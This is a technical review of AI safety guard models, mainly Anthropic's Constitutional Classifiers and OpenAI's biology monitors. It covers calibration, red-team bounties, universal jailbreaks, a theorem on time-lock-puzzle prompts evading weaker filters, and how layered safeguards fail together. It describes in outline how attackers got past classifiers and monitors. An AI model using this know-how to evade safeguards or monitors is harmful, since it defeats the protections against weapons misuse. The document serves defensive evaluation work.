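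ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of verdicts in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 850 right, and gives another 1,000 with 60% confidence and gets 600 right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 5%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 test sets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Under jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard can classify prompts accurately and still give unreliable probabilities.

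Two years later, calibration was still poor. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve public guards on seven datasets that they had kept out of their own guard's training. Average calibration errors ranged from 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8% for the smallest Granite Guardian, with Qwen3Guard 8B at 13.8%. Their own guard had the lowest average error, at 8.75%. That guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, whereas most guards predict the label directly.

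Bad calibration can make a guard model miss harmful content. On one set of responses, ShieldGemma 2B ranked the harmful ones above the harmless ones fairly well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. But it scored most of the harmful ones below 0.5, and at that threshold its F1 was only 0.26. If nearly all of its flags were correct, that F1 means it missed about 85% of the harmful responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them.

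Operators cannot choose a useful threshold for some guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images. One outputs only a label and had a calibration error of 4.3%. The other writes out its reasoning first, and its scores were almost exactly zero or one in 99.8% of cases. When its false alarm rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

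A guard can have low calibration error and still be useless. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a guard that gives every response a 0.1% probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing. Confident mistakes are also the hardest to find by review. Reviewers who check the responses scoring just below the threshold won't see a harmful one that the guard scored close to zero.

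### How many harmful items a test needs

Suppose a guard catches all 300 harmful items in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the items are a random sample and the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. At *m* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is 4.9%, and it is smaller for higher miss rates. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that *m* is below about 1%.

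With no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that *m* is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful items without a miss. With three misses in 300, the measured rate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%. The items also have to be independent. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* includes 4,417 attack prompts in both English and Russian, which its developers note are translations of the same items. They show whether a guard works in both languages, but they don't count as 8,834 independent attacks.

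A random sample of harmful responses takes a lot of reading to collect. In a service where one response in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 responses to find 300 harmful ones. They can't use the guard to shorten the search, because they would find only the harmful responses it catches.

Reading a sample of the passed responses takes less work but shows little. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, the guard flagged 950 harmful responses and passed about 994,000 responses. If reviewers read 3,000 of the passed responses and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of all passed responses, or nearly 1,000, could still be harmful. The guard could therefore have missed about half of all harmful responses.

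No random sample, however large, can rule out a successful attack. The 1% limit applies to items drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker chooses them differently. A guard that misses 0.5% of harmful items has a 22% chance of passing the 300-item test without a miss. An attacker who finds one of the items it misses can then use that item repeatedly, with a miss rate close to 100%. Some companies therefore also pay experts to spend weeks or months trying to break their safeguards.

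## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under sustained attack

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paid outsiders to attack two generations of its guards, called Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation.

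### Training data generated from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that sets out what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the restricted topics include buying and purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the permitted topics, the classifiers refuse too many harmless questions.

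A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on every topic in the rules. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some to resemble known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The training data also includes harmless conversations from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate the data again without collecting real examples by hand.

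The team used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier is a streaming guard that estimates, after every token, how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If it flags the response, the response stops.

The Qwen team had to locate the start of the harm in each training response. Sharma and colleagues avoided that work by giving every token the label of the whole response. For a response of *T* tokens with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the main part of the training loss is

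Σ BCE(*y*, *p*_t), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

where *p*_t is the classifier's estimate after token *t* and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The classifier therefore learns to predict where a response is heading, even while the text so far is harmless.

### An automated test, a bug bounty and a public challenge

For the automated test, the team used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to build classifiers that detect chemical weapons content, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software generated thousands of jailbreak prompts, and the team kept only those that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement of the work, reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

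If every jailbreak that got past the classifiers would also have worked without them, the classifiers missed 4.4/86, or about 5%, of the harmful responses that Claude would have given. This rate is closer to *m* in the formula for the residual harmful rate than most published miss rates are, because it leaves out prompts that Claude would have refused anyway.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance, but the same rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations.

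The bug bounty tested an earlier prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. The team estimates that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so Anthropic describes the test as more than 3,000 hours. Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

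This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would make it useless as a product. No single system in the paper therefore had both the bounty result and the 0.38-point increase in refusals.

The team found that a bug was behind one report that had looked like a complete success. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but the intervention failed because the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens to the user.

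The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal.

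Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on what it found. But a real attacker could keep trying for much longer than a week.

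The automated test measured the share of a fixed set of attacks that got through, and those attacks could not adapt to the classifiers. The bounty and the challenge tested whether anyone, given some time and a reward, could find a strategy that worked on every question. One person could still find such a strategy against a system that does very well on the automated test.

The lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty also does not show that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the challenge. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, as the challenge suggests, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

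Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the bounty prompts with different parts of the system switched on. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against the normal Claude. These rates are low because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Claude's own training stopped very few of these prompts, so the system relied almost entirely on the classifiers to prevent harmful answers.

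### Universal jailbreaks as a test standard

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic tests its classifiers mainly against such jailbreaks because it assumes, in its February 2026 risk report, that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions along the way.

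The most successful bounty participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If a project needs ten such answers and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. If it needs twenty, the chance falls to about 0.004%. With a universal jailbreak, the attempts are no longer independent. A strategy that works on one question works on nearly all of them, so the attacker can finish the project.

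The same risk report says that many effective universal jailbreaks are public and get past the refusal training of most current models, so a guard backed up only by that training is a single point of failure.

A system can pass this standard and still give out dangerous information, as the prototype did. Nine of the 113 reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail level. Anthropic also acknowledges that a non-expert might get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help, in which case a brief jailbreak would be enough. It considers this less likely than a long project but says it cannot be confident.

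Results also depend on what the tester counts as a successful jailbreak. The bounty required half the detail of an unguarded answer, and some participants met that threshold with very long answers that were of little use. Anthropic noted in 2026 that developers and governments have no agreed framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Different companies' claims that nobody found a universal jailbreak are therefore hard to compare.

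### A classifier that reads both sides of the exchange

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had first attacked the earlier design and found inputs that led both of its classifiers to pass harmful content. These inputs worked because neither classifier compared the response with the prompt, and a response can look harmless alone but harmful next to its prompt.

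Two of the attacks that got past the classifiers also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. An attacker who relied on them would get much less reliable scientific advice. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's abilities less.

The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt, then judges the prompt and response together as Claude writes. The team needed no new training because the existing input classifier also did this job well. But the exchange classifier is larger than the old output classifier, and using it on every response increased the computation the safeguards required by 50%.

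To reduce compute, the team built a cascade. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, screens every exchange and sends the roughly 10% it flags as suspicious to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The team could make the small classifier's threshold very sensitive because a flag only sends the exchange to the main classifier. The threshold also had to be sensitive because the main classifier never receives exchanges that the small one doesn't flag.

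The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the two-stage design. A newer main classifier and more efficient software had already reduced compute by a factor of three.

### Linear probes

As Claude processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Claude needs them to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

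*p*_t = σ(*W* · *ψ*_t + *b*)

*ψ*_t is the activations at token *t*, *W* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Training changes only *W* and *b* and leaves Claude unchanged.

The probe adds very little computation because it reuses the activations Claude has already computed while processing the text. In Cunningham and colleagues' example with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all of the model's layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

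A probe that scores every token can easily raise false alarms, so the team trained it on the average score over 16 tokens. One stray high score then has little effect. When deployed, the system uses a running average instead, which needs less memory.

They also changed the training loss to deal with harmless openings. Take two answers to the question about a locked car that both begin with roadside assistance, and suppose that only one goes on to explain how to defeat the lock. If every token carries the label of the whole answer, training pushes the classifier towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, which is too high for both. The new loss gives each token a weight proportional to

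exp(*z*_t / *τ*)

where *z*_t is the averaged score before its conversion into a probability, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights differ. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get very little weight. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful answer a low score at almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer costs it a great deal. This is a direct remedy for the premature flags that Fang and colleagues and Lenin and colleagues found in other streaming guards.

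On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It missed fewer than the cascade's small classifier and did about as well as the main one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the main classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the small and main classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the main classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe and the main classifier tended to make mistakes on different exchanges.

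In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two scores then count for 55% and 45% of the decision. In a month-long shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without acting on it, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the classifier. The classifier doesn't check the rest, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses. Google DeepMind also uses cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of one month's research.

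### Cost, refusals and vulnerabilities at each step

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities and attempts |
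|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

The compute figures cover only the safeguards, not Claude itself. Anthropic's headline 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the design that used the most compute (150/3.5 is about 43). The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the old pair of classifiers and about 8-fold compared with the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

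Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper. The old pair in the table is a newer version of that design with different thresholds, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic. From that rate, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, but its rate is still very low, at 500 refusals per million requests, some of which are presumably correct.

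The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. If it were as easy to attack as the old pair, it would still, by chance, have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time. The evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps is somewhat stronger. The three designs that do so together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

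Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and began giving participants sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the later designs may be better than they look in the raw comparison. The designs also guarded different Claude models.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Against the old pair of classifiers, they had found four attacks that worked on all eight questions at the half-detail level, after an average of 27 hours each. They had found one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

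If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, a test of 1,736 hours without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that finding one takes more than about 580 hours on average. Ten people working full-time would together work 580 hours in about a week and a half.

The cascade's test results depended heavily on who did the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

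Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the American and British governments also found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to rethink the design of its safeguards instead of only patching the vulnerability. In February 2026, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Automation makes hours of human effort a less reliable estimate of how hard an attack is, because a program can run continuously.

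Anthropic's bounty remains open, pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and averages more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic has changed the classifiers repeatedly since 2025 and generally runs a separate bounty before deploying a major change. Each published result therefore describes one version, which may no longer be in use.

### The argument that a weaker filter cannot catch everything

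Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some failures would remain however much a company tested and retrained its guards. They prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that is much faster than the model can distinguish every harmful prompt from ordinary ones.

The proof uses a tool from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing time to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

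*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, this takes *t* squarings, one after another, and extra processors do not help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ball and colleagues show that a prompt can contain such a puzzle and still look, to any fast filter, just like an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time can solve it and act on the harmful request inside. A filter with much less time cannot even detect that there is a request.

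The result depends on several assumptions:

- The filter does much less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because an operator with an equally powerful filter could use that model to answer users in the first place.
- Time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- Ordinary prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. A filter that refused everything would be safe and useless.
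- While in use, the filter cannot see the model's weights or internal activations.
- The model is one that solves the puzzles and follows what it finds. The theorem says that for any model there is a second one, almost identical on ordinary prompts, that behaves this way.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since the theorem does not show that Claude or any other real model meets it. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They cite a flaw in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that looked theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but the theorem still doesn't predict that real chatbots will be attacked this way.

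They prove related results under other assumptions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no practical filter, even one more powerful than the model, can detect the harmful prompts. They also show that extra computing power may not help filters that read the response. That proof defines harm by a standard that neither the model nor the filter can check, such as what happens when somebody acts on the text. It could apply to a business plan with a hidden bad effect, but it is much less relevant to instructions for making a nerve agent, which an expert can recognise by reading them.

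The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter fails, so a guard that misses one harmful response in 100,000 is consistent with it. The practical question is how much work an attacker needs to do to find an input that gets through, and the tests are more informative about that than the proof.

Some evidence suggests that weak filters do worse in practice, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

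### How far reading internal signals answers the argument

The theorem assumes that a filter cannot see the model's activations, so it doesn't apply to a linear probe, which reads them. A probe also avoids the fast filter's problem, because it doesn't have to recover a harmful request itself. If Claude recovered the request and began to answer it, some trace of the request would have to be in Claude's activations, where the probe could look for it.

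The probe could still miss a harmful request. It calculates one weighted sum of the main model's activations, and the model could represent the request in a form that no weighted sum separates from harmless ones. Another Constitutional Classifier labeled the probe's training examples, so the probe may also have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. The classifier that Aziz and colleagues tested also read the main model's activations, yet its misses caused most of Gemma's failures.

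Anthropic argues that an attacker can more easily manipulate what Claude writes than how it represents a request internally. This is plausible, but the test on 7,000 old exchanges cannot confirm it, because the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat other classifiers. The 198,000 attempts on the final system are better evidence, but those attackers faced the probe and the external classifier together, so the results do not show how well the probe would resist attacks on its own.

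The final system also gives the external classifier a large weight. Suppose the system refuses when the combined score reaches 50% (Anthropic has not published the real threshold). If an attack causes the external classifier to output a 1% chance of harm, the probe's output has to be about 98% to stop the response, so 95% would not be enough. The averaging helps when the probe raises a false alarm, but it also allows a weaker external filter to outweigh a correct signal from inside the model.

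Anthropic has since tried using the whole model as its own guard. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involved a harmful request. This takes little extra compute because Claude's stored results for the conversation are still in memory, and the guard is by definition as capable as the model. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

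Self-assessment closes the gap in ability that the theorem relies on, but Ball and colleagues mention that with any filter as powerful as the model, there is the problem of ensuring that the filter itself can be trusted. An input that leads Claude to give a harmful answer may also lead it to judge that answer leniently. The 78% figure does not show how often this happens, because conversations that both Claude and the stronger classifier missed do not lower it.

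Self-assessment also runs after the response, so it can monitor misuse but not block it. In its February risk report, Anthropic said it had given less priority to monitoring after the fact because the results had not been useful enough to act on. By October, Zhang and colleagues had reported that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

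## OpenAI's two-stage monitors and the value of a second guard

OpenAI also uses a cascade to keep its models from helping with biological weapons, but the first stage detects the topic and the second judges harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the design for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs software on a user's behalf. OpenAI rated the model's biology capability "High", a rating meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the rating as a precaution.

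### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

The safeguards share a written taxonomy of biological content. "Weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, growing or modifying an infectious agent, which vaccine researchers may also need. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with dual-use topics.

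Two monitors then check all traffic, including the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer. A fast topic classifier decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, the classifier passes it to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the content before assigning it to a category and deciding whether the user may see it. For example, if a student asks how vaccines work, the topic classifier should escalate the answer and the reasoning monitor should clear it.

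OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for people who are trying to create a biological threat. It bans their accounts and, in extreme cases, may notify the police.

OpenAI published recall and precision for each monitor, measured on different material:

| Monitor | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Prompts and responses resembling real traffic, with machine-made labels for biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
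| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases labelled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Neither recall figure gives the miss rate on harmful responses in real use. The topic classifier's 96% is the share of all biology content it catches. Harmful biology content could be easier to recognise than average or, if someone has disguised it, much harder. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% comes from cases OpenAI picked because they were difficult, so it probably does better on plainer ones.

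OpenAI acknowledges that, even with the monitors, users could sometimes briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions before the system blocked the final answer. It judged that this text would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

### When a second guard helps and when it hurts

A second guard can lower the miss rate or raise it, depending on how the system combines the two verdicts. Suppose the guards miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful responses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share that both guards miss is

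*J* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If either guard can block a response alone, a harmful response gets through only when both miss it, so the system's miss rate is the joint miss rate, *J*. If the second guard checks only what the first one flagged, the system blocks a response only when both flag it. A harmful response then gets through when either guard misses it, so the system's miss rate is *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *J*.

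The table applies this to two guards that each miss 5% of harmful responses and flag 0.5% of harmless ones, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation | Misses, either may block | False alarms, either may block | Misses, both must flag | False alarms, both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.75% | 0.0025% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.85% | 8.3% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

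When either guard can block a response, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes the pair almost seven times as likely to miss a harmful response as they would be if their errors were independent. The second guard still catches 95% of harmful responses overall, but only about two-thirds of those that the first guard passes. An operator choosing a second guard should therefore test it on the first guard's misses, because its average score is a poor guide to how many of them it will catch.

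When both guards must flag a case before the pipeline intervenes, correlation between them helps somewhat because their misses overlap instead of adding up. But the pair still misses at least as many cases as the weaker guard would alone. Anthropic's cascade has the same limit, which operators accept because the arrangement takes little compute and produces few false alarms.

ChatGPT agent's safeguards combine the two arrangements. The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor must both flag a response, while the main model can refuse on its own. If the two published recall figures applied to the same harmful responses, the monitors together would miss 19.6% of them with independent errors, and between 16.2% and 20.2% however their errors were correlated. Improving the topic classifier could not reduce the combined miss rate below 16.2%, because the reasoning monitor would still miss that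 share.

The correlation between the monitors' failures and the main model's matters far more. On prompts from biologists who were trying to get forbidden information, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time and unsafely 12.1%. With the monitors' 19.6% miss rate, an unsafe response would reach the user on about 2.4% of such prompts if the failures were independent, 6.2% at a correlation of 0.3, and the full 12.1% if the monitors missed everything that the model got wrong. These figures are illustrations, because the three rates come from three test sets, but they show how little can be concluded from testing each layer separately.

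### Why safeguards fail on the same inputs

Guards often learn from the same examples, because developers use the same public datasets and some train one guard on another's verdicts, as the Qwen team did with its streaming guard. If two guards are trained on the same data, a kind of request missing from that data will be unfamiliar to both, and both can learn the same mistake from a wrong label.

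The two guards may also start from the same language model. Fine-tuning a model as a classifier leaves most of its knowledge unchanged, so guards built on the same model will tend to have trouble with the same languages and technical subjects. A main model from the same family will tend to share these weaknesses.

Shared definitions of harm have the most predictable effect, because if two policies permit the same content, both guards will pass it even when they work perfectly. On the exam-style biology questions from WMDP, Alibaba's published scores imply that generative Qwen3Guard flagged about 4% and WildGuard about 6%, if every question counts as harmful. Even with no overlap, they would have caught only about 10% together. OpenAI used one taxonomy to train ChatGPT agent, build its monitors and select accounts for review, so a dangerous request that the taxonomy wrongly treats as low risk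 could get past all three. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about the boundaries and that some high-risk content may leak as a result, though it expects excessive refusals to be more common.

Karne's 2026 experiment makes it possible to estimate the correlation between several public guards and a main model's own refusals. For the most indirect versions of the harmful requests, the published percentages imply these values:

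| Guard | Correlation between the guard's misses and the main model's compliance |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.08 |

All four correlations are positive, and including the blunter versions would probably raise them, because both the guards and the main model handled those well. The lowest correlation is for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that reasons about a written policy before answering. It still missed 45% of the requests that the main model answered, so a low correlation doesn't make up for a high miss rate.

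Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion. Iyengar's language model judges often accepted the same wrong answers, and pairing Anthropic's main classifier with a linear probe helped more than pairing it with a second text classifier. A guard that uses different evidence seems to add more than another guard of the same kind, though there are too few comparisons to tell how much more.

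### What outside testers found in 2025

All these correlations describe fixed sets of inputs. But an attacker searches for inputs on which every layer fails, so safeguards that look nearly independent on a test set may still fail together under attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran such a search for OpenAI. It found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching, which began with the o3 model and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that all seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, so changing the main model was evidently not enough to stop them. OpenAI patched all seven attacks. The testers had unusual help, including access to the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policies.

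Layered safeguards did limit the damage in another test. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers but not all. It considered the system more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. The system card also says that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and calls this "a potential single point of failure if compromised".

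A third group of 16 people with relevant doctorates sent OpenAI 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the problem in some of these cases and decided on review that the content in the others was allowed. Those decisions again depend on the definition of harm, since a permitted answer never counts as a miss.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

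Later in 2025, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, the same High rating in biology and activated the associated safeguards. OpenAI still used the two-stage structure a year later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but had changed how the topic stage works.

That stage now has several classifiers. Some read text, and others read the main model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's probes do. A flag from any one of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. If two topic classifiers each missed 4% of harmful biology content, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the pair would miss 1.3%. As in Anthropic's cascade, the extra false alarms matter little because a flag only triggers another check. OpenAI requires agreement before the monitors block a response.

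The reasoning monitor still misses some cases. In the 2026 card, OpenAI evaluates the two stages together on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. This combined evaluation is a better measure of the cascade than separate recall figures because it reflects any overlap between the two stages' errors.

For some higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause a response while the model is writing it. A separate check then determines whether the text is harmful, and the system blocks or resumes the response. A false alarm by the activation classifier only delays the response briefly.

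OpenAI also trains the main model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Tests without production classifiers suggest that these refusals have become much stronger. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological harm, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The comparison favours the newer model, because OpenAI generated the attacks to defeat earlier ones. However, half of the attacks came from an attacking program that OpenAI didn't use to train GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement isn't just memorisation of known attacks.

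Four private organisations later attacked GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. This let them look for weak points in each stage, which ordinary users cannot easily do. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own searches, which also used the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and the company added defences against them.

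In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Before the release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards turned on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one set of requests, SecureBio asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models. The versions with full production safeguards refused them every time.

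The classifiers would have protected users from this fault, but they would also have hidden it from anyone who tested only the complete system. For these requests, the classifiers had become a single point of failure. OpenAI fixed the problem after SecureBio reported it, and the updated model refused every request even with the classifiers off. Switching off one layer at a time, as SecureBio did, directly tests whether a system has two working safeguards.

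### Evidence beyond the current message

A reasoning monitor assesses the content it is given, whereas account-level enforcement can use a person's behaviour over weeks. Enforcement is therefore a different kind of safeguard, and it makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. If a guard misses each attempt independently with probability 5%, an attacker will trigger 19 flags on average before the first success. With enforcement, a few of those flags may be enough to lose the account, rather than just taking up the attacker's time.

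This fits OpenAI's assumption that someone building a biological weapon would need to question the model for weeks or months. To test the process, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through enforcement. Every active tester was queued for human review, and the reviewers banned their accounts. By 2026, OpenAI had added milder measures, such as extra monitoring or a setting that makes the model refuse more dual-use requests, so it no longer had to choose between a ban and no action when a flag was doubtful.

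Enforcement still depends partly on the monitors, because their flags help determine which accounts get a closer look. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak may never trigger a flag. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts, though OpenAI tries to detect this.

Safeguards that use different evidence can still share software, and a fault in that software can stop several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. At Anthropic, one setting disabled two safeguards together. The correlation between two guards' verdicts does not measure this risk, because researchers measure it while both guards are running.

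### False alarms and cost

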